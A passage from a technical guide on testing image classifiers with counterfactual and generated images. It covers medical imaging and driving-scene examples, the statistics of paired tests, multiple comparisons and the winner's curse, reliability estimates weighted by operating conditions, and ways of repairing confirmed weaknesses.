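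A real comparison group may contain more sick or elderly patients, which would change the results regardless of the scanner. The researchers therefore matched the groups on pneumonia and age for X-rays, and on breast density for mammograms. They measured X-ray performance by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier more consistently scores pneumonia cases above the rest. For mammograms, they used the AUC. As a baseline, they applied five simple perturbations to the original images: blurring and changes in gamma, contrast, brightness and sharpness.

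The table compares the predicted changes in performance with the real ones. Kendall's *τ* measures agreement in ranking as the share of pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Change | Correlation, counterfactual | Correlation, best simple perturbation | *τ*, counterfactual | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
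| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 0.53 | 96% |

The counterfactual images also gave the closest estimate of the size of the real change in 9 of 11 comparisons. For classifiers tested on Philips images, their estimates of the change in average precision were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best simple perturbation. For classifiers tested on images from IDC, the other manufacturer, blurring did about as well (0.031 against 0.032).

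This is good evidence that the counterfactual images work better than the simple perturbations, but the perturbations are a weak baseline. Each had one fixed strength, and Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the right strength is hard to choose. The direction scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because performance generally fell on the new mammography scanners and always predicting a drop would have done about as well as the 96% in the table.

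### Why the correlation is high and the ranking poor

The scanner test gave a correlation of 0.93 but a *τ* of only 0.49, probably because it pools two opposite changes. Nine classifiers got worse when moved from IDC to Philips images, while nine others got better when moved from Philips to IDC images.

Suppose that in both the counterfactual and the real test, one group loses 0.06 on average and the other gains 0.06. Individual classifiers scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.016, and a classifier's scatter in one test is unrelated to its scatter in the other. The correlation is then

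0.06² / (0.06² + 0.016²) ≈ 0.93

although the counterfactual test gives no information about which classifier in a group will do best.

The ranking fits this explanation. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, and 81 of them contain one classifier from each group. If the two tests order all 81 of these pairs the same way and agree on the other 72 only by chance, *τ* would be 81/153, or 0.53. The reported 0.49 is slightly lower, so the counterfactual test probably ranked the classifiers within each group no better than chance.

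For recorded sex, separating the two groups could also contribute at most 0.53, so the reported 0.70 includes some correct ranking within the groups. In the combined test, separating the four groups could contribute 0.77 of the reported 0.83. In mammography, separating the three scanners could contribute up to 0.69, so the reported 0.53 is no evidence of correct ranking within a scanner.

A hospital can therefore use such a test to check whether a change of scanner is likely to cause problems. Stammel and colleagues also recommend it for comparing the robustness of models, but their scanner results don't support that use. The real comparison groups contained only 121 pneumonia cases for Philips and 153 for IDC, though, so the differences between classifiers may have been mostly due to chance, which no test could predict.

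### What the generator had already seen

Stammel and colleagues trained one generator per dataset on images from all the scanners and both sexes, including any missing from a given classifier's training data. They excluded the test patients and the diagnoses from the generator's training. As they say, the results therefore apply to changes the generator has learned from real examples, not to a scanner missing from its data. The method mainly reduces the need for labels, since a hospital still needs X-rays from the new scanner but no radiologist has to diagnose them.

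Withholding the diagnoses also carries a risk, because the generator may learn signs of pneumonia as part of a scanner's look. In the test data, 6.1% of images from one scanner show pneumonia, compared with 2.0% from the other. When the generator changes the scanner, it may add or remove some of these signs, which would make the original label wrong. Radiologists could check a sample for this, but Stammel and colleagues leave that to future work.

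Automatic checks can catch cruder faults. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) warn that a synthetic medical image can look realistic and score well on standard measures but still show implausible anatomy. Their toolkit, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, reports the share of synthetic images that break at least one anatomical rule.

For one mammography scanner, the Senograph 2000D, the counterfactual test underestimated the drop in AUC. The simple perturbations left the AUC almost unchanged and missed the real result by 0.033 to 0.040, so the real drop was probably around 0.04. The counterfactual images missed the real result by 0.031, which suggests that they revealed only about a quarter of the drop. A tester who trusted the counterfactual figure would have greatly underestimated the risk of using the classifier with this scanner.

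### Edited X-rays when real ones are rare

For some conditions, hardly any real images exist. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains should raise false alarms on patients who still have a drain after the lung has recovered. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) had only 16 test images that showed a drain without a pneumothorax. They made 628 more by editing the pneumothorax out of other X-rays.

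Their method uses two masks, one for the region to change and one for the region to keep. At each drawing step, the text prompt affects only the region to change. The rest of the picture may adjust slightly, which avoids a visible border, and the program then restores the region to keep. When the drain is in the region to keep, the pneumothorax disappears and the drain stays. When the researchers tried LANCE on the same task, it removed the drain as well.

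They also edited signs of COVID-19 out of X-rays. One COVID-19 classifier was trained on data in which all the positive cases came from one source and all the negative cases from another, so it could succeed by recognising the source.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, biased training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
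| COVID-19, two sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The more robust classifier in each pair serves as a control. If the edits had left the disease visible or ruined the images, it should have failed too. On the edited pneumothorax images, the biased classifier was wrong 82.1% of the time and the robust one was right 81.7% of the time, so both must have happened on at least 63.8% of the images.

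This control makes the weakness credible but does not measure its real size. Pérez-García and colleagues caution that a performance drop on edited images may not reflect performance in practice, because the edits may be poor. They modelled the experiment on an earlier study that found the same weakness in pneumothorax classifiers. That finding supports the direction of their result.

Even 16 real images can confirm a weakness this large. A tester would expect about 13 errors at an error rate of 82%, but only about one at the classifier's ordinary rate of 7%. However, 13 errors in 16 images are compatible with any true rate from about 54% to 96%.

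### Failures that carry over at a different rate

Results for everyday photographs are similar. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used the image generator Imagen to look for errors in a ResNet-50. The network tended to mistake flies on flowers for bees, and crayfish in nets for chain-link fences. The researchers then collected 30 real photographs of each kind with Google Image Search.

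| Subject and error | Error rate, generated images | Errors on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly taken for a bee | 0.0014% | 0 of 30 |
| Fly on a flower taken for a bee | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish taken for a fence | 0.00047% | 0 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net taken for a fence | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |

The real errors occur where the generated images predicted them, but the samples are small. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time. The corresponding chance for the four fence errors is about 6%.

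The error rates on generated images don't carry over to real ones. The real samples suggest rates of roughly 7% and 13%, eight or nine times those on the generated images. Imagen's pictures were easier to classify in general. The network misclassified 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish in ImageNet's test photographs, but less than 1% of the plain generated ones. The rate was also very different with another generator, DALL·E 2, where 9 of 30 flies on flowers were classified as bees. ConvNeXt-B likewise mistook PromptAttack's orange minivans for snowplows far more often in real photographs than in generated pictures.

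Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, also found generated images easier to classify than real ones. They tested a ResNet-50 on images with increasing amounts of generated snow, rain or fog. Accuracy stayed at about 95% in lighter weather and then fell, but even at the strongest setting it was higher than on real photographs of the same kind of weather. The researchers suspect that the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. If so, the generated images are better for isolating the effect of weather, while the real ones give a better idea of the errors to expect in use. The weather settings have no physical unit, so a tester can't tell which one corresponds to an ordinary snowfall.

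Generated images can also be harder than real ones. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that vision-language models generally did worse on synthetic scenes, some of which had unusual proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control. A synthetic error rate may therefore be too low or too high. The 45-point drop that Sivakumar and colleagues measured could likewise be too large or too small, because they compared their pictures with existing collections of difficult photographs, not with real photographs of the same scenes.

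Such differences may arise because networks detect traces of generation that people miss. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a network easily distinguished real photographs of big cats and bears from generated copies, many of them photorealistic. Even so, the errors of models trained on synthetic images gave at least a rough indication of their errors on real ones.

### Ranking models under one condition

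Comparing many models under a single condition is a better test of whether generated images can rank models than pooling several conditions. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison with 40 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. A diffusion model redrew Cityscapes scenes from their label maps and a text description that included a phrase such as "in fog". The table gives the correlation between the models' average IoU on these images and on real ones, for two versions of the generator.

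| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Streets in India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Good models tend to do well in all conditions, so some correlation would appear even without generated images. For fog, performance on ordinary Cityscapes images had a correlation of 0.78 with performance on real foggy images, and the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not improve on that. For night scenes, the generated images were much more useful, with a correlation more than twice that of the ordinary images.

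Averages over all classes can also hide poor agreement on some classes. For pedestrians, the correlation ranged from 0.52 in rain to 0.86 in India. For riders it ranged from 0.16 to 0.55, and for bicycles in India it was −0.16. Loiseau and colleagues note that some of the classes with low values rarely appear in those conditions. Whatever the reason, a tester concerned about cyclists should not rely on the overall figure.

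Earlier work with image filters was less encouraging. Loiseau and colleagues cite *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) as finding that robustness to artificial changes transfers little, if at all, to natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that it transfers only sometimes, and proposed choosing the filters more carefully. Even a high correlation doesn't prove that an artificial change resembles the real one. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did (0.680 against 0.349).

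### Confirming a finding on a small real sample

These studies support treating a counterfactual failure as a prediction that the model will also do worse on real images with the same property. A tester can check the prediction as follows:

1. Write down the property, the predicted increase in errors and the smallest increase that would matter, before collecting any images.
2. Collect real images with the property from the system's operational design domain, and similar images without it. Leave out any image that the developers used to train the model or the generator, or to find the weakness.
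3. Ask people who have not seen the model's predictions to confirm the label and the property in each image.
4. Run the unchanged model on both groups and calculate the difference in error rates, with a confidence interval.
5. If the result contradicts the prediction, check the edits for unintended changes and the real groups for confounders.

Collecting the images is usually the hardest step. Vendrow and colleagues note that searching an existing collection by text works only if the collection contains suitable images. A search with CLIP may also favour images in which the property is easy to recognise, so it helps to take some new photographs as well.

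The number of images depends on the difference the tester wants to detect. If the error rates are *p*₁ with the property and *p*₂ without it, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

images for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For error rates of 30% and 5%, that is about 33 images per group. For 10% and 5%, it is more than 430. A small sample can therefore confirm only a severe weakness.

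Suppose a counterfactual test predicts that hats raise the error rate by 25 percentage points, and the tester photographs 40 people with hats and 40 without. If the model makes 13 errors on the people with hats and 2 on the others, the difference is 27.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 44. This confirms the weakness but leaves its size uncertain. If the model instead makes 4 errors on the people with hats and 2 on the others, the difference is 5 points, with an interval from about −6 to 17. This rules out the predicted 25 points, but hats could still raise the error rate by 10 points.

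## What the measured errors say about reliability

Suppose a classifier decides whether a crop from a car's camera shows a pedestrian. A tester takes 500 photographs of pedestrians in clear weather, adds light fog to each with an image editor, and gets these results:

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Right in clear weather | 395 | 55 |
| Wrong in clear weather | 15 | 35 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. To judge the classifier's reliability from this drop, we need to know how the tester obtained these 500 pairs and how often the car drives in fog.

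### Reading one paired result

The answer goes from right to wrong in 55 pairs (*b*) and from wrong to right in 15 (*c*). With *n* = 500 pairs,

drop = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 40/500 = 8 percentage points

Another 500 photographs would give a slightly different drop. To estimate how different, the tester scores each pair 1 if fog spoiled a right answer, −1 if it corrected a wrong one and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is

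(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² = 0.1400 − 0.0064 = 0.1336

The standard error of the drop, its typical sampling error, is √(0.1336/500), or about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the drop, from about 4.8 to 11.2 points.

The 90% and 82% come from the same set of photographs. Mistakenly treating them as results from two separate sets gives a wider interval, from 3.7 to 12.3 points, because it ignores that a photograph that is easy in clear weather tends to be easy in fog too. The same mistake is common in tests of language models, according to Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They calculate that it typically makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large in comparisons of a compressed model with the original, so real losses look like noise.

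McNemar's test, from 1947, asks whether fog has any effect at all. If it had none, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the tester would expect about 35 of each kind. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 40²/70 ≈ 22.9

If there were no effect, this number would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of tests and would reach 22.9 in about two tests in a million. When few answers change, the tester should calculate the exact probability of such a split by treating each changed answer as a fair coin toss, as Kübler and colleagues do.

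The statistic doesn't depend on the 430 pairs with unchanged answers. If the same 55 and 15 changes had occurred among 5,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 22.9, but the drop would be only 0.8 points. A large statistic is therefore strong evidence that an effect exists, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Several edits of one photograph

The calculation assumes 500 independent pairs. If the tester instead made five foggy versions of each of 100 photographs, the five pairs from each photograph would share an original. If the classifier got that original wrong, none of the five could go from right to wrong. The foggy versions would also be alike, so a person in a pale coat in front of a pale wall might disappear in all five.

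If *m* edits share each photograph and their scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the drop grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With five edits and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The interval becomes about 2.4 to 13.6 points, and the McNemar statistic no longer has its usual meaning. If the five edits always gave the same result, the tester would effectively have only 100 pairs, and the interval would be about 0.8 to 15.2 points.

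Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests of language models. One test, MGSM, contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, much like ten edits of each photograph. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a test with many questions about each text passage, the ratio was 3.05.

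Miller's remedy is to calculate a clustered standard error. For a paired test, this is

(1/*n*) × √ Σ (total deviation within photograph *j*)²

summed over the photographs, where an edit's deviation is its score minus the average score. A statistical model with one shared correlation for all photographs is an alternative. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two agree when the correlation really is the same everywhere, but that Miller's formula still works when it varies.

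The number of photographs can also overstate the number of independent cases. The Goldilocks method of Sivakumar and colleagues produced 178,170 pictures from 9,950 ImageNet photographs, about 18 for each. But since the method uses only the photographs' labels, the class may be a better unit to count than the photograph, and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. This could matter for a difference of one or two points between models, though hardly for a drop of 45 points.

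### Searching through many edits

Most testers try other edits besides fog. Suppose this one tries 200, including rain, umbrellas and dark coats, and tests each at the 5% level. If none of them has any effect, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 will still look significant. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as 64% for 20 independent tests and over 99% for 100.

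If ten of the 200 edits are really harmful and the tester detects them all, the other 190 will add about 9.5 false alarms, so roughly half of the reported weaknesses will be false. This proportion, averaged over many repetitions, is the false discovery rate. A tester can limit it to 5%, for example, or set the stricter goal of a 5% chance of any false alarm. A simple way to meet the stricter goal is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The fog result's p-value, about 0.000002, is well below this threshold.

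Smaller weaknesses may not pass the stricter level. With 500 pairs and about 70 changed answers, it requires a drop of about 6.1 points instead of 3.3. The chance of detecting a true 5-point drop falls from about 85% to 25%. In a safety test, a missed weakness can be worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense to use a lenient level for the search and a strict one for confirmation.

Another option is to test fewer edits and choose them better. In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose likely weaknesses, then looked for them in tables of data. They compared this method with five tools that search the data directly. On new data from patients with prostate cancer, the worst slice found by one of those tools had an accuracy gap of at most 1 point for each of four models. The gap was 18 to 26 points for SliceLine and 26 to 37 points for their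 own method. They also planted weaknesses in three of five groups in simulated data. Their method did best but still missed 38% of them, while SliceLine missed 70%.

### Why the worst edit looks worse than it is

An edit can rank worst in a search because it really harms the classifier's performance, because the photographs it was tested on happened to be difficult, or both. The measured drop for the worst edit therefore tends to be too large, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

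If none of the 200 edits had any effect and their results were independent, the worst would still show a drop of about 4.6 points on average. With only 50 photographs per edit, it would show about 14.5. Picking the worst result also exaggerates real weaknesses. If ten edits, including fog, each truly caused a drop of 5.5 points, the worst of the ten would show about 8 points on average, which is the drop the tester measured for fog. The interval of 4.8 to 11.2 is valid if the tester planned to test fog from the start, but not if the tester chose fog because it was the worst of 200.

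Small samples make this much worse. PromptAttack's search covered 1,230 descriptions, with 16 pictures each. In a search of that size, a classifier with a true error rate of 10% on every description would by chance get at least 6 of the 16 pictures wrong on about four descriptions. Metzen and colleagues avoided this problem for the orange minivans by measuring the error on 1,000 pictures. At least 984 of these were new, so the 30% error rate is a fair estimate for such generated pictures.

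The general remedy is to search on one set of photographs and confirm on another. The tester has to divide the photographs before editing them, because otherwise versions of the same photograph could end up in both sets. Suppose the tester adds light fog to 500 new photographs, and 48 answers go from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is now 6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 9.1 that needs no correction for the 200 edits in the search.

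Splitting has drawbacks when photographs are scarce. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that it removes the winner's curse but widens the interval, and that a search using fewer photographs may not pick the true winner. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction that needs no split. It also allows for any dependence between the candidates, which is useful when all 200 edits use the same photographs.

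Testing on fresh photographs does not correct a fault in the editor. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a case where an estimate is far too optimistic because the underlying model is wrong, even though the analyst uses separate data to choose and to evaluate. Similarly, if the editor blurs faces whenever it adds fog, it will blur faces in the new photographs too. Zhang and colleagues use a partial check in their slice search: they test whether errors rise with the strength of the condition, here the amount of fog. But an editor's side effects may also grow with the strength of the edit, so a steady rise cannot rule them out.

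Some searches keep only the hardest edit of each image, so the resulting accuracy drop is a worst case. Sivakumar and colleagues report results for LANCE, the caption-editing system, with both a random accepted edit for each image and the hardest one. Reporting both is good practice because only the random edits provide an estimate of how much a typical edit lowers accuracy.

### From one condition to overall use

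Engineers define a program's reliability as the probability that it runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The same classifier can therefore be more reliable in a dry city than in a foggy one. If conditions *k* cover all use without overlapping,

overall error = Σ exposure(*k*) × error(*k*)

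where exposure is the share of pedestrians the car meets in that condition.

Suppose the tester also tries dense fog, and the classifier misses 60% of the pedestrians. The exposures might be 98.8% for clear weather, 1% for light fog and 0.2% for dense fog. If the error rates on edited images also hold on the road, the overall error rate is

0.988 × 10% + 0.01 × 16% + 0.002 × 60% = 10.16%

Without any effect of fog it would be 10%, so missing most people in dense fog barely changes the average.

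The harm from a miss can vary greatly with the weather. In clear weather, the classifier usually gets another chance to detect the person a moment later, or the driver sees them. In dense fog, neither may happen in time. Suppose a miss is 10 times as likely to end in a collision in light fog as in clear weather, and 100 times as likely in dense fog.

| Condition | Exposure | Error rate | Share of misses | Share of collisions |
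|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.8% | 10% | 97.2% | 42% |
| Light fog | 1.0% | 16% | 1.6% | 7% |
| Dense fog | 0.2% | 60% | 1.2% | 51% |

Dense fog accounts for about one in 80 misses but half of the collisions. Reducing the error rate in clear weather from 10% to 9% would lower the overall error rate by almost one percentage point and prevent about 4% of the collisions. Reducing the error rate in dense fog to 10% would lower the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points but prevent about 43% of the collisions.

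The result also depends on exposures, which are often little more than guesses. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its expected score is 87% if nine tenths of its work resembles the easier test, but 59% if nine tenths resembles the harder one.

Logs from actual use help, but they contain few examples of rare conditions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses a range for each exposure. In the standard form of this method, if *m* of *M* logged cases fall in a condition, its exposure lies between

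*m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*)

where *s* sets how cautious the range is and is often 1 or 2. If two of 1,000 logged pedestrians were in dense fog and *s* is 2, the exposure is between 0.2% and 0.4%, and dense fog accounts for between 51% and 68% of the collisions.

Even a complete list of conditions cannot replace these frequencies. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists combinations of faults that can degrade a car's camera. Its grid for wear and use alone has 108 rows, covering faults from a scratched lens to a displaced sensor, and only one row describes a camera with none of these faults. The grid works well for its intended purpose, writing requirements. But a test with equal numbers of images per row would consist almost entirely of images from faulty cameras, so its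 average error would not measure the error in ordinary driving.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a better classifier makes no errors at all on 300 images. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a classifier's error rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 randomly sampled images would be about 4.9%. Because this is just under 5%, a tester who sees no failures in 300 such images can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound after *n* images without a failure is about 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 images. A single failure raises the number needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to 473.

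This argument requires the images to be independent random draws from real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) builds this requirement into its measure of reliability, the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. It also distinguishes testing to find as many failures as possible from testing to estimate how often they occur.

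Counterfactual images belong to the first kind of testing because the tester chose the fog, the editor drew it, and several images may come from the same photograph. Three hundred foggy images without an error would show that the classifier can handle this editor's fog on similar photographs, but not whether it can handle snow. If the images came from only 60 photographs and the classifier's results always agreed across edits of the same photograph, the upper bound on the error rate in fog would rise to almost 5%.

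An intensive search that found no failures is still encouraging, arguably more so than correct answers on 300 easy random images. But nobody knows how likely the search was to find a weakness if one existed, so we cannot calculate an error rate from its result.

### Reliability models based on the operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, built a reliability model that applies the exposure formula to very small regions of possible images:

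1. Divide the space of inputs into cells so small that all images in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from a dataset how much of real use falls into each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use and add up the results.

For points on a square, this took 62,500 cells. Images would need far too many, so Zhao and colleagues first compressed them to 8 or 16 numbers and then tested only the most-used cells. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary test error was 2.35% and the modelled error was 3.65%. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 8.5% and 23.4%. The modelled error is higher because it includes errors on slightly altered versions of the images, and the CIFAR10 classifier was sensitive to such changes.

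The accuracy of the 23.4% figure depends on assumptions that Zhao and colleagues state openly. They assume that the dataset has the same mix of images as real use, although developers often balance their datasets on purpose. They assume that every variation within a cell is equally likely, although real variations depend on light and weather. For cells without any labelled images, they treat the classifier's majority answer as correct, which would hide a cell where the classifier is usually wrong. They also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent.

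One of their suggestions, useful well beyond this model, is that a cautious tester can set the error rate to 100% for conditions with no test results. If the pedestrian tester has no results for snow, and snow accounts for 1% of encounters, the overall error rate could be up to one percentage point higher than calculated, which is several times the effect of both kinds of fog.

### CUBICS

A method from August 2026 uses larger regions that people can name. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations such as "fog at dawn or dusk", one for every combination of the recorded conditions. For each situation, the method counts successes *r* and failures *s* and estimates the success rate as

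(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

In effect, the method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a handful of cases cannot produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. It also reports an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which shrinks as cases accumulate. When it is unclear which situation an image belongs to, the method divides the case between the possible situations. For example, a miss with an 80% chance of having occurred in fog counts as 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for the alternative. The method then weights each situation by how often it occurs.

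The researchers applied this to a current object detector and the people in BDD100k, the collection of driving scenes.

| Situation | People | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

Leaving out the foggy cases would raise the overall figure by only 0.04 points, so this is a real example of a weakness that barely shows in an average. Its size is quite uncertain, because the 22 cases are compatible with a detection rate from about 10% to 44%. The range should be wider if several of the people were in the same picture. Herd and colleagues conclude that fog at dawn or dusk needs more testing, or that the car should not rely on the detector in those conditions.

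There was only one case of a truck in fog at night. The detector missed it, and the formula gives a detection rate of 33%. That rate comes mostly from the imaginary success and failure, so the uncertainty of 0.67 is more informative.

Weighting the situations by frequency gave the same overall estimate as pooling all the results, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The two estimates matched because the frequencies came from the same dataset as the results. For a car in a foggier region, the developer would have to supply that region's frequencies, and the overall estimate would change.

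Like the model of Zhao and colleagues, CUBICS depends on assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant within a situation. Failures may in fact cluster, for example on people in dark clothing at night, and the rate may drift over time.
- The situations cover everything the car will meet. Conditions that nobody listed do not count towards the result.
- The weather and lighting labels are mostly right. When Herd and colleagues moved clear-day results into the fog category on purpose, the estimate for fog became too favourable, and even a small share of wrong labels had a visible effect.
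- Every miss counts equally, whether the person is close to the car or far away.

Defining situations more narrowly would relax the assumption that the failure rate is constant within each one, but it would also create many more combinations, and most would soon have as few cases as the combination of fog and dawn.

Counterfactual images can show which rare situations need more real data. Adding them to the counts *r* and *s* would be a mistake, because 500 edited images would outweigh the 22 real people in fog and make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

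### Which claims the results support

On fresh photographs, the classifier made clearly more errors with added fog than without it, which supports the claim that it has a weakness to added fog. The claim extends to real fog if the pedestrian is still visible in most of the edited images and the classifier also makes more errors on real foggy photographs.

Such tests can also show that one classifier is more sensitive than another. Suppose a second classifier loses 4 points on the original 500 pairs, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.9, while the first loses 8, with an interval from 4.8 to 11.2. The intervals overlap, but that does not settle the comparison. Both classifiers saw the same images, so the tester should subtract their scores pair by pair. By Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference between two drops is

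√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

If the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the interval for the 4-point difference is about 0.4 to 7.6, so the first classifier is probably more sensitive to this fog. If the scores were uncorrelated, the interval would include zero.

The results do not support the claim that the classifier has no other weaknesses. Even if all 200 edits had been harmless, they would cover only the conditions that someone thought of and the editor could draw. A small sample can also miss a moderate weakness within those conditions.

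To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester needs a random sample of the pedestrians that the cars actually meet, with correct labels. The errors measured in counterfactual tests do not give this rate. A random sample of 5,000 would estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point, but it would contain only about ten people in dense fog, too few to estimate the error rate in fog. A more efficient method is to collect, say, 500 real cases from each condition and weight the results by how often the cars meet pedestrians in that condition. Counterfactual tests help the tester decide which conditions to sample separately.

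## Repairing a confirmed weakness and testing again

Once real photographs have confirmed a weakness, the developer can retrain the classifier or change the conditions in which people rely on it. The right response depends on the cause of the weakness and on whether more images of the condition that triggers it are available.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real images of the slice | The condition is rare in the training data but possible to photograph | Slow and expensive |
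| Train on counterfactual images | Real images are scarce and the edits have passed the checks | The classifier may learn the generator's faults |
| Reweight the training images | The training data already contain varied examples of the slice | Adds no new examples |
| Restrict the conditions of use | The system can do without the condition | The system becomes less useful |
| Detect the condition in use and hand over | A person or another system can take over in time | Missed detections and false alarms |

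Collecting more images helps only if a shortage of them caused the weakness, so this made more sense for character 23 in the simulated town than for character 9.

Reweighting makes errors on the weak slice count more during training. If each of 20 foggy photographs counts 50 times, they have as much influence as 1,000 ordinary ones, but they still show only 20 scenes, and the network may simply memorise them. Zhang and colleagues used reweighting to repair an object detector that missed bicycles. They gave more weight to training images that matched the slices their search had found, and the detector improved more than with ordinary further training on all the bicycle images. General robustness training did not help on the Goldilocks images and is no substitute for targeted repair.

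### Restricting use and handing over

A developer who cannot repair a classifier's weakness in dense fog can remove dense fog from the operational design domain. This doesn't work for every slice, because a carmaker cannot keep children or people in dark coats away from its cars.

The system also has to notice when it leaves its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews programs that do this by flagging inputs unlike the training data. Its example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may barely appear in the training data, and another sign may appear there without the model having learned it. A monitor that looks for unusual images could easily miss this last kind of gap, just as it would not flag a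 person in a hat. For a confirmed weakness, the developer may therefore need a detector for that particular condition.

Suppose a fog detector recognises 90% of dense fog and raises a false alarm in 1% of other encounters. In the earlier example, 0.2% of pedestrian encounters were in dense fog, and the classifier missed 60% of those people. With the detector, misses in dense fog without a warning fall from 0.12% to 0.012% of all encounters. But about 85% of the warnings would be false alarms, and drivers might start to ignore them. The correct warnings help only if the driver can take over in time and sees better than the classifier. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to plan the response to an alert before deployment, including the immediate action and the later correction.

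### Retraining on counterexamples

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for classifiers that give right answers for irrelevant reasons. In October 2025, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, presented a way to repair such classifiers, called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). It repeats four steps:

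1. For each training image, a search alters the image to make the classifier choose a different class.
2. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, compares the two images and judges whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

Suppose a classifier uses a copyright tag as evidence of a smile. The search can then change the prediction for a serious face to "smiling" by adding a tag. The teacher labels the new picture "not smiling" because the mouth hasn't changed, and the picture is added to the training data with that label. With enough such pictures, the tag no longer predicts the label. Nobody has to suspect the tag in advance, because the search changes whatever the classifier relies on.

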